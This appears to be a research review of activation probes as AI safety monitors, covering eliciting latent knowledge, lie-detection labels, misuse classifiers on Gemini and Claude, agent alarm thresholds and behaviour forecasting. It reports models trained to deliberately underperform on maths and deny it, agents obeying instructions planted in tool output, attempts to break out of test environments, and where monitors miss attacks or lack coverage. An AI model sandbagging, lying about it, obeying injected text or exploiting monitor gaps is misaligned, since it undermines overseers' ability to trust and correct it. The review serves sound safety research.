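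### The diamond in the vault

So far the researchers have known the right answer for their test cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the case where people can't judge the truth for themselves, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, and sometimes because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner sees only the predicted pictures and wants to know which will happen.

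The system may well represent the difference, since accurate predictions could require a model of what the robber does. So the owner might train a probe on its activations, using labels from people who watch the footage and mark whether the diamond is safe. The probe could learn to report whether the diamond is there, which ARC would call a direct translator, or whether a person watching the footage would believe it is there, which ARC would call a human simulator. The two give the same answer on every case that people label correctly, so they differ only when a robbery fools the people watching.

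Adding more labelled data of this kind makes the problem worse if it includes successful robberies, because people will label those cases "safe" and the human simulator will fit the labels better than the direct translator does. Jayabahu could resolve the same ambiguity by adding rival cases labelled with the true bit, but the vault's owner has no such labels.

One possible remedy is to train on robberies that the researchers staged themselves, because then they know the truth even when the footage is convincing. ARC suggests toy versions, such as a grid world where a robot can push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras, so that nobody notices when a robber later takes the diamond. It expects simple training to work there, since the human simulator has little reason to be easier to learn in such a small world. For the same reason, success in a toy world would be weak evidence about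 a large model. A probe trained on tricks that people know about would have to detect tricks that nobody has recognised.

Probes can also be trained without human labels, as in contrast-consistent search. But that method can find someone's opinion instead of the truth, and the opinion of a person fooled by the footage would meet its criteria as well as the truth would.

Researchers could also train a probe on easy cases and hope that it learns to detect the truth and generalises. Smith and colleagues, writing about deception detectors, object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they do not claim that it will fail. They argue that a developer would need such evidence before taking a costly step like pausing a deployment. ARC proposes flagging cases in which the diamond appears on camera for an unusual internal reason. It does not yet have an adequate definition of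 an explanation for this purpose, and says there is a good chance that finding the explanations will be impossible.

### Labelling deception

A model's false statement might be a mistake, so to label it a lie, a researcher has to claim that the model believes otherwise, which the researcher cannot observe directly. To label it strategic deception, the researcher must also claim that the model is trying to make someone believe something false.

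Smith and colleagues describe several ways such labels go wrong. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Role-play also makes labels doubtful. In one scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, although Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as fiction.

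A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. An instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have that effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

*Telling FIBS* avoids some of these problems by ignoring intent and looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence that the model believes a fact: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or the model has fitted training data that it could not have fitted without learning it. The first is the easiest to apply because the label depends only on the text, and most of the labelled training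 data uses it. The other two require inferring the belief from what the model does elsewhere.

That inference is often unreliable. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One had been trained to believe that its user was a woman, but on new tasks it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. When a lie detector does poorly on such models, the labels may be more at fault than the detector, and good results are just as hard to interpret.

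For their own models, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the chain of thought showed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already detect in some other way. The selection also favours detectors that read the chain of thought, which is partly why a language model that did so had the best balanced accuracy, 0.82.

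One of these models deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English and denies doing so. The probe from *Telling FIBS* reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model's denials. The researchers argue that the probe was working and the label was wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, so the model may hold this belief while doing maths but not when interviewed.

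This explanation is plausible but risky, because if researchers can blame the label whenever a probe fails, no test can count against the probe. They need evidence about what the model believes that comes from neither the probe nor the model's statements. Smith and colleagues suggest looking at agents, since a model that uses tools can act in ways that contradict what it says.

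## Running a probe as a monitor on live traffic

Requests for help with a cyberattack are easier to label than lies, because a security expert can read a request and judge it. The best evidence on probes in everyday use comes from monitors for this kind of misuse. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such probes to score the prompts people send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their work informed the probes the company deployed.

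Many legitimate security prompts read like attacks, such as students asking how famous breaches happened or developers asking for help finding holes in their own code. Kramár and colleagues call these prompts hard negatives and measure false alarms on them separately from those on ordinary traffic. They trained the probes on only 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and the long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000. The harmful long prompts contained a short harmful request and a huge amount of ordinary code.

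### Combining scores over a million tokens

A linear probe gives every token a score, and the monitor has to turn these into a single score for the prompt. The simplest way is to average them:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average score is 2 in a 400-token prompt and about −0.999 in a million-token prompt, so a probe with a cut-off of 0 catches the request in the short prompt but misses it in the long one. In the Gemini tests, the averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

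Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small neural network first converts each activation $x_j$ to a shorter list $y_j$, and the probe then computes

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Each of the $H$ "heads" has two learned lists of weights, $v_h$, which gives the token its score, and $q_h$, which determines how much that score counts. If one head in the example counts each harmful token 100 times as heavily as a harmless one, the short prompt now scores 4.94, but the long one still scores −0.88 because its 999,800 harmless tokens outweigh its 200 harmful ones. The real attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues' results show no false alarms on long inputs, although they describe the probe's problem there as overtriggering.

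Maximum pooling keeps just the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

With maximum pooling, harmless text can no longer dilute the score, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million exceeded the cut-off by chance, a 400-token prompt would have a 0.04% chance of a false alarm and a million-token prompt a 63% chance. When maximum pooling was applied to a probe trained with attention, the probe missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. Using maximum pooling in training as well reduced the false alarm rate to 7.76%, which is still far too high.

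The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head,

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. With equal weights, one stray 5 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row average 5. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

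The table compares the main designs. "Ordinary" prompts exclude the hard negatives, and the last column is a weighted error over all nine test sets.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
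| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling by itself. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for those prompts do not fit in the training machines' memory.

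Like long inputs, the shift to attacks spread over several turns of conversation caused trouble. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, and Flash missed 13.51%. No design was best on every test set.

### Choosing the cut-off

To set a cut-off, the developer has to decide how many missed attacks are worth one false alarm. In the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimise, the weights express this decision:

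$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 if $e_i$ is a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 if it is a false negative rate, and 2 if it is a false positive rate on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Suppose one cut-off gives 0.2% false alarms on ordinary traffic and 15% misses, and another gives 0.7% and 8%. The weighted sums are 50 × 0.2 + 5 × 15 = 85 and 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 8 = 75, so the second cut-off is better under this rule. A false alarm on a hard negative has the lowest weight because the company can tolerate occasionally blocking a harmless request that looks like an attack.

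These weights are a judgement, and they affect which detector scores best. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. With the old weight, the selected probe design raised false alarms on 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.71% of short attacks. Its weighted error was 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash has the lower error with the new weight.

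Choosing a good probe design helped more than picking the best of 100 training runs by validation error. Picking the best run lowered test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run, while a typical run of the best design had 3.9 points less test error than a typical run of the averaging probe. The run that did best on validation data often did much worse on the test data than the best run there.

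The error bars are wide. For a probe, the 95% interval estimates how much the result would change if someone trained another 100 versions and picked again. For a language model, it reflects only the uncertainty from the test set's limited size. In resampling, the selected probe beat the linear probes every time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. This is good evidence against averaging on long inputs, but little evidence about how the leading probes rank. Neither interval accounts for changes in what users send. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

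### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million short requests, of which 100 are attacks, though the real proportion may be quite different. The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless requests and misses 8.58% of attacks, so the monitor would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 78 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 590 hours to review them all. If the monitor refused flagged requests automatically, it would refuse about 7,000 harmless ones.

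Catching more attacks would barely help with this. A probe that caught all 100 attacks would still raise the same 7,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms. One alarm in 12 would then be real, and the review time would fall to about 90 hours.

The AlphaEvolve design flagged 0.1% of short ordinary prompts and missed only slightly more short attacks than the selected probe, but it flagged 1.72% of long ordinary prompts. If one request in ten were that long, its overall false positive rate would be about 0.26%, more than double the rate for short prompts. An operator therefore needs to know the mix of short and long prompts in its traffic as well as the error rate for each.

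### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade can reduce false alarms by sending doubtful cases to a slower and better detector. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs for the probe's score. The monitor passes a request that scores at or below the lower cut-off and flags one that scores at or above the upper cut-off. It sends anything in between to a language model, whose answer is final.

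The cut-off search sorts the validation requests by probe score and starts by assigning all of them to the language model. It then reassigns requests to the probe from the two ends of the list, where the probe is most confident, always choosing the end that adds less error per language-model call avoided. Some reassignments reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The cascade therefore has its lowest error when the language model handles only a small share of requests.

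With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues mostly report that it sent about 8% of requests to Flash, though one appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of a cascade's cost comes from calls to Flash. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash roughly 2% of requests if those were of average length. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every price, even though the calculation ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

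The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the intervals overlap, and the cascade's interval relies on treating the cascade's error as a weighted average of the error rates of the probe and Flash. This approximation is doubtful because it assumes that the requests sent to Flash are typical, when the cascade selects them for being hard.

### Anthropic's classifiers on Claude

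Kramár and colleagues give no error rates from live use, but Anthropic has published some for a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores the exchange continuously as Claude writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

Continuous scoring makes training harder. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless stretch that could equally have opened a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on such openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, call the result $\bar z_t$, and weight the penalty at each token by

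$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and was set to 1. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.75% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single stretch of high scores gets most of the weight and is heavily penalised, which is appropriate because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

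In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of blocking it outright. The system then bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Without the classifier, refusing everything the probe escalated at the same setting would block about 5.5% of traffic, which would make the system unusable.

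The paper compares four generations of the system, with computing cost relative to the first:

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

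Adding the probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth of what the cascade used without it, but refusals rose slightly. The large drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises is relative to an older published figure of 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to compute. It also gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Harmful queries are so rare that the two rates are nearly the same, and the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%.

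The misses cannot be estimated this way on live traffic, because nobody has labelled the queries that passed. The evidence on misses comes from people Anthropic recruited to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate of the four systems.

On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe and a small text classifier together caught more than either did alone and more than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the mixing weights on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. This is fairly good evidence that using activations can improve a monitor that otherwise reads only text. However,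 the probe raised more false alarms than the text classifiers on legitimate scientific requests.

Anthropic seems to have extended the approach to cyberattacks. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity chapter of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company uses probe classifiers covering three categories of activity to monitor for cyber misuse, and it restricts the model to vetted partners.

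A monitor can only catch misuse in the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026, although it had first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside organisations testing the cyber abilities of unreleased models work with weaker safeguards than the public does. A published miss rate leaves out all such traffic, whether the monitor reads activations or text.

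### Alarm policies for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. If the scores at different steps rise and fall together, the chance could be as low as 5%. The error rate for a single step is therefore not enough to predict how often an operator will interrupt a harmless task.

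Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a probe becomes an alarm only when someone has specified what counts as one case, when the monitor takes its reading, where the cut-off lies and what burden an alarm imposes. Gao represents each task by its highest score and sets the cut-off using the highest scores from harmless tasks set aside for the purpose.

This takes more data than one might expect. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks as the cut-off and wants at most 5% of future harmless tasks to exceed it. The cut-off will be too low if the sample contains no task from the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so $m$ must be at least 59. A limit of 10% needs 29 tasks, and the 0.1% rate from the earlier illustration would need about 3,000. The tasks must also come from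 the same population as those in live traffic and be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten tasks.

Gao applied this standard to four datasets, and no monitor met it. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor combining activations with the wording of the text had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the high-stakes cases with a cut-off meant to allow at most 5% false positives. Its actual false positive rate was 0.7%, so the cut-off was much stricter than needed, partly because it was set using only 69 harmless examples. Activations still helped, since a monitor using only simple text features caught 38% at the same 5% limit.

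The results for agents were worse. In AgentDojo, a test in which a tool returns text containing planted instructions, the monitor had to predict whether an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model would carry them out. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but with a cut-off for the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied at least once. The main monitor, which read a single token, had a false alarm rate of 18.7% with a cut-off meant to keep it to at most 10%, evidently because the harmless test cases differed from those used to set the cut-off. A second test, on a web application, had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few for any cut-off to meet the standard. Gao's procedure therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count the resulting zero false alarm rate as a success.

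Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can also mean choosing the worse monitor. In an exploratory run on a different task, predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically to do well at low false positive rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals caught at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%. The same approach failed at the 5% budget.

These are small experiments. The two on agents used activations from one layer of one modest model, and the 38 AgentDojo cases fell short of Gao's preset minimum of 40. They are better evidence that a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm than that probes cannot monitor agents. Gao also did not measure how disruptive an alarm is, which depends on the response to it. Anthropic has adopted a drastic response for a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment. An alarm blocks the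 agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person, as eSecurity Planet reported in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). That may suit a few internal tests, but at a 40% false alarm rate per task it would stop an agent from doing much useful work.

### When the model changes

A cut-off can also go wrong when the traffic stays the same, because companies often update their models and each update can shift the activations that a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each cut-off to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or cut-off. They made 18 such comparisons using 16 public model updates.

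In ten of the 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on a million harmless requests would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. It measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though many more harmless prompts then exceed the cut-off. A developer who checked only the AUROC after the update would conclude that the probe still worked.

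The developer can fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the cut-off until the probe flags 1% of them again. This needs no new labels, and in the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim describe the result, it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The fix works only to the extent that the stored prompts resemble what users currently send. To measure how many attacks the probe now misses, the developer still needs labelled examples of attacks.

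## Predicting behaviour before it happens

The monitors on Gemini and Claude score existing text, either a user's request or the part of a reply written so far. Forecasting a model's behaviour would give operators more time to act. They could send a question to a stronger model, stop a reply before it goes wrong, or reject a dataset before training on it.

A forecast is only worth having if it beats cheaper guesses. If a model solves 70% of its tasks, always predicting success is 70% accurate, yet it never identifies a failure. The guesses to beat depend on what the forecast is about:

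| What to forecast | Guesses it must beat |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will succeed, before its first output token | The more common outcome every time; a score from the question's length or wording |
| An event later in the same answer | Alarms at random positions with the same false alarm rate; rules that check the text so far |
| Behaviour over repeated runs | The average over all prompts; a language model that reads one run |
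| A change of character caused by training data | "No change" every time; a language model that reads the data |

AUROC already takes care of the constant guesses, which score 0.5. Researchers have to test the others separately.

### Success before the first token

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem. A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its turn. Each probe uses the activation at one of these tokens, after the model has processed the whole question but before it has written anything. To get labels for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right.

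GPT-OSS has three reasoning settings. The table gives AUROCs on maths problems for a linear probe, a small neural network on the same activations, and two baselines that use only the question's text.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural network | Wording only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
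| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe beat the text baselines at every setting, but its forecasts got worse as the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues think this is because the activations keep tracking how hard a problem is for people, while a model that reasons at length solves many problems that people find hard. They tested this on competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and these ratings was 0.83 or 0.84 at all three settings (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). For a probe trained to predict the model's own success rate, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

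The neural network's 0.76 at the high setting suggests that the information is still there, but in a form that a linear probe can't separate. This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar network did far worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate, with a correlation of 0.11.

The wording baseline's AUROC fell by 0.10 between the low and high settings, compared with 0.14 for the linear probe, so much of the decline may have little to do with activations. The outcome may depend less on the question when a long and partly random stretch of reasoning follows the prompt. The figures are also noisy, partly because they include a 30-question competition on which the model got 93.3% right at the high setting, leaving only two failures for the probe to rank. On coding problems, where extra reasoning raised the success rate only from 77% to 79%, the linear probe scored 0.71,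 0.67 and 0.69.

Even modestly accurate forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or reasoning settings, then sent each question to the option with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one maths benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most accurate option at about 70% lower cost. A bad forecast in this setting leads to an unnecessary expense or a wrong answer to a maths problem, so errors matter much less than they would in deciding whether an agent is safe to run.

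### Warning of a loop or detecting one

A forecast from the prompt doesn't show when in the answer something will go wrong. To predict that, a probe has to score each token as the model writes, and an alarm counts as a warning only if it comes before the failure starts. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its token limit.

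The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its marks on the test data. The researchers then trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before each loop. They set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the loop-free validation answers triggered it.

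The measure of warning was the position of the first alarm minus the position of the loop's first token. If three loops all start at token 1,000 and their first alarms come at tokens 700, 950 and 1,300, the differences are −300, −50 and +300. Two of the three alarms are then warnings, and the median alarm comes 50 tokens early.

The table compares the probe with two rules that use no activations. One measures how much of the recent text repeats itself. The other raises an alarm only when an answer reaches the token limit.

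| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Detected loops with an alarm before the start | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus | Repetition rule | 0.9815 | 30% | 148 tokens after |
| Apertus | Token limit | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Llama 3.1 | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | Repetition rule | 0.9953 | 36% | 231 tokens after |
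| Llama 3.1 | Token limit | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Repetition rule | 0.9981 | 20% | 192 tokens after |
| Mistral | Token limit | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |

The token-limit rule has a nearly perfect AUROC but is useless as a warning. AUROC ignores timing here because it uses only the highest token score in each answer, wherever that token appears. De Negri and colleagues showed this on Apertus by deleting every score except the highest in each answer. The AUROC didn't change, but only 1% to 2% of the first alarms still came before the loop.

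Alarms at random positions are also early for 25% of the loops they catch on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The probes on Apertus and Llama clearly beat these rates, but the repetition rule barely does. The researchers also trained versions with extra weights in the layers below the probe, which require a second pass through those layers. With or without the extra weights, the median first alarm on Apertus and Llama came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. That is enough for software to stop the answer or start a new one, though the study did not test either.

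On Mistral, the median first alarm came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop had started. The Mistral probes flagged tokens just before a loop about as often as tokens much earlier in the answer, so they gave no clear warning of it. They still caught 99% of the loops eventually, which makes them reasonable detectors.

The warnings on Apertus and Llama may also be less impressive than they look. Loops in these models usually start after a normal answer would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking how long the answer has run. On two sources of prompts held out of training, the basic Llama probe gave an early alarm for only 20% of the loops it caught, and its median alarm came after the loop had started.

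### Behaviour over repeated runs

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so one answer is only a sample of what a model might do. An operator can run the same prompt many times, but this takes a lot of compute when each run involves thousands of reasoning tokens. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) did these repeated runs once, to build training data, and then trained a forecaster that needs only one run.

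The forecaster predicts how likely another run is to give the same answer, and how much less often the model would give that answer without a particular part of the prompt. To produce the labels, the researchers ran the model ten times on each original prompt and ten times on each shortened one. If the model answered "true" in nine runs on the original prompt and three on the shortened one, the removed part clearly mattered.

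On Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the measured rates, compared with 0.224 for GPT‑5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs. For removed parts of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.653, GPT‑5.4 0.417 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.522. The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute of the other two models. But the comparison favours the forecaster, because it was trained on many labelled runs of Qwen3.5-2B and the other two were not.

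The forecaster isn't an ordinary probe. It is a copy of the model with a prediction component attached, and the researchers retrained the whole copy. Their tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show how much this mattered:

| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy of the model | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Retrained copy, without the reasoning text | 0.316 | 0.714 |
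| Same architecture, starting from random weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Original model unchanged, only the added component trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

The last row is the closest to a probe, and it did no better than a network that started from random weights and had to learn everything from the text. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the forecaster's advantage comes from training on the model's past runs rather than from reading its original activations. In the table, dropping the reasoning substantially hurts predictions for repeated answers but makes a difference of only 0.009 for removed parts of the prompt, although the paper concludes that it substantially hurts both tasks.

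### Forecasting the answer's activations

Another approach makes its prediction before the model starts to answer. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) use a model's activations while it reads a prompt to predict its activations while it answers. They took half a million prompts from real conversations and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times. At one layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and then over the four answers. They then trained a separate network to predict this average from the prompt's activations.

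They score the predictions by the fraction of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{\mu}_i - \bar{A}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \bar{A}_i - \bar{A} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the forecast for prompt $i$, $\bar{A}_i$ is the measured average, and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all prompts. If activations had a single entry, three prompts might have measured averages of 2, 4 and 6 and forecasts of 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors would then add up to 2 and the squared distances from the overall average to 8, so $R^2$ would be $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. Always predicting the overall average gives an $R^2$ of 0.

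The network scored 0.87 on new prompts of the same kind. Without further training, it scored 0.73 on a collection of prompts that elicit odd behaviour from models and 0.68 on an instruction-following test. A linear version scored 0.78, 0.61 and 0.50 on the same three tests, in that order.

These figures are high, but much of what they measure is probably mundane. A prompt in French about cooking will usually get an answer in French about cooking, and the activations will reflect that. He and Jiralerspong's comparison between models supports this. An older model's activations on the prompt predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations with a score of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5's own activations in the same experiment. For Gemma 4, a model from another company, the scores were 0.82 with the older model's activations and 0.85 with its own. Most of what can be predicted must therefore be available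 to any competent model that reads the prompt.

To test whether the forecast helps to predict behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on real answer activations to detect things like deception and safety failures, then applied them to the network's forecast activations. This worked better than a baseline probe trained directly on the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviours they tested, though some of the gains were small.

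The network computes the forecast from the prompt's activations, so the forecast can't contain information that those activations lack. Its advantage must come from what the network learned about how prompts lead to answers, and that learning needed no behaviour labels. This could be useful when labelled examples of a behaviour are scarce. But this test used prompts from the same collection that supplied part of the training data, and another language model labelled the behaviour.

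They also trained networks to predict how much the answers to a prompt would vary. On Qwen3.5, the networks ranked prompts by variation fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.83 across the test sets, but overestimated the amount of variation by 30% to 96%. On Gemma 4, the highest correlation was about 0.37. The variation matters at least as much as the average when checking whether a model occasionally does something alarming.

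### Changes of character from training data

Further training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. A model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice may start to misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers usually discover such changes by testing the finished model. If they could predict the changes from the data, they could avoid training such a model.

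In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as "evil". Researchers can find one with the same subtraction that produces a simple probe, using replies that show the trait and replies that don't. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the Anthropic work showed that researchers can use these vectors to identify training data that will give a model the trait.

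The method compares each training reply with what the model would have written by itself. For a trait direction $v$ and $N$ training examples,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v \cdot (a_i - a_i^0)$$

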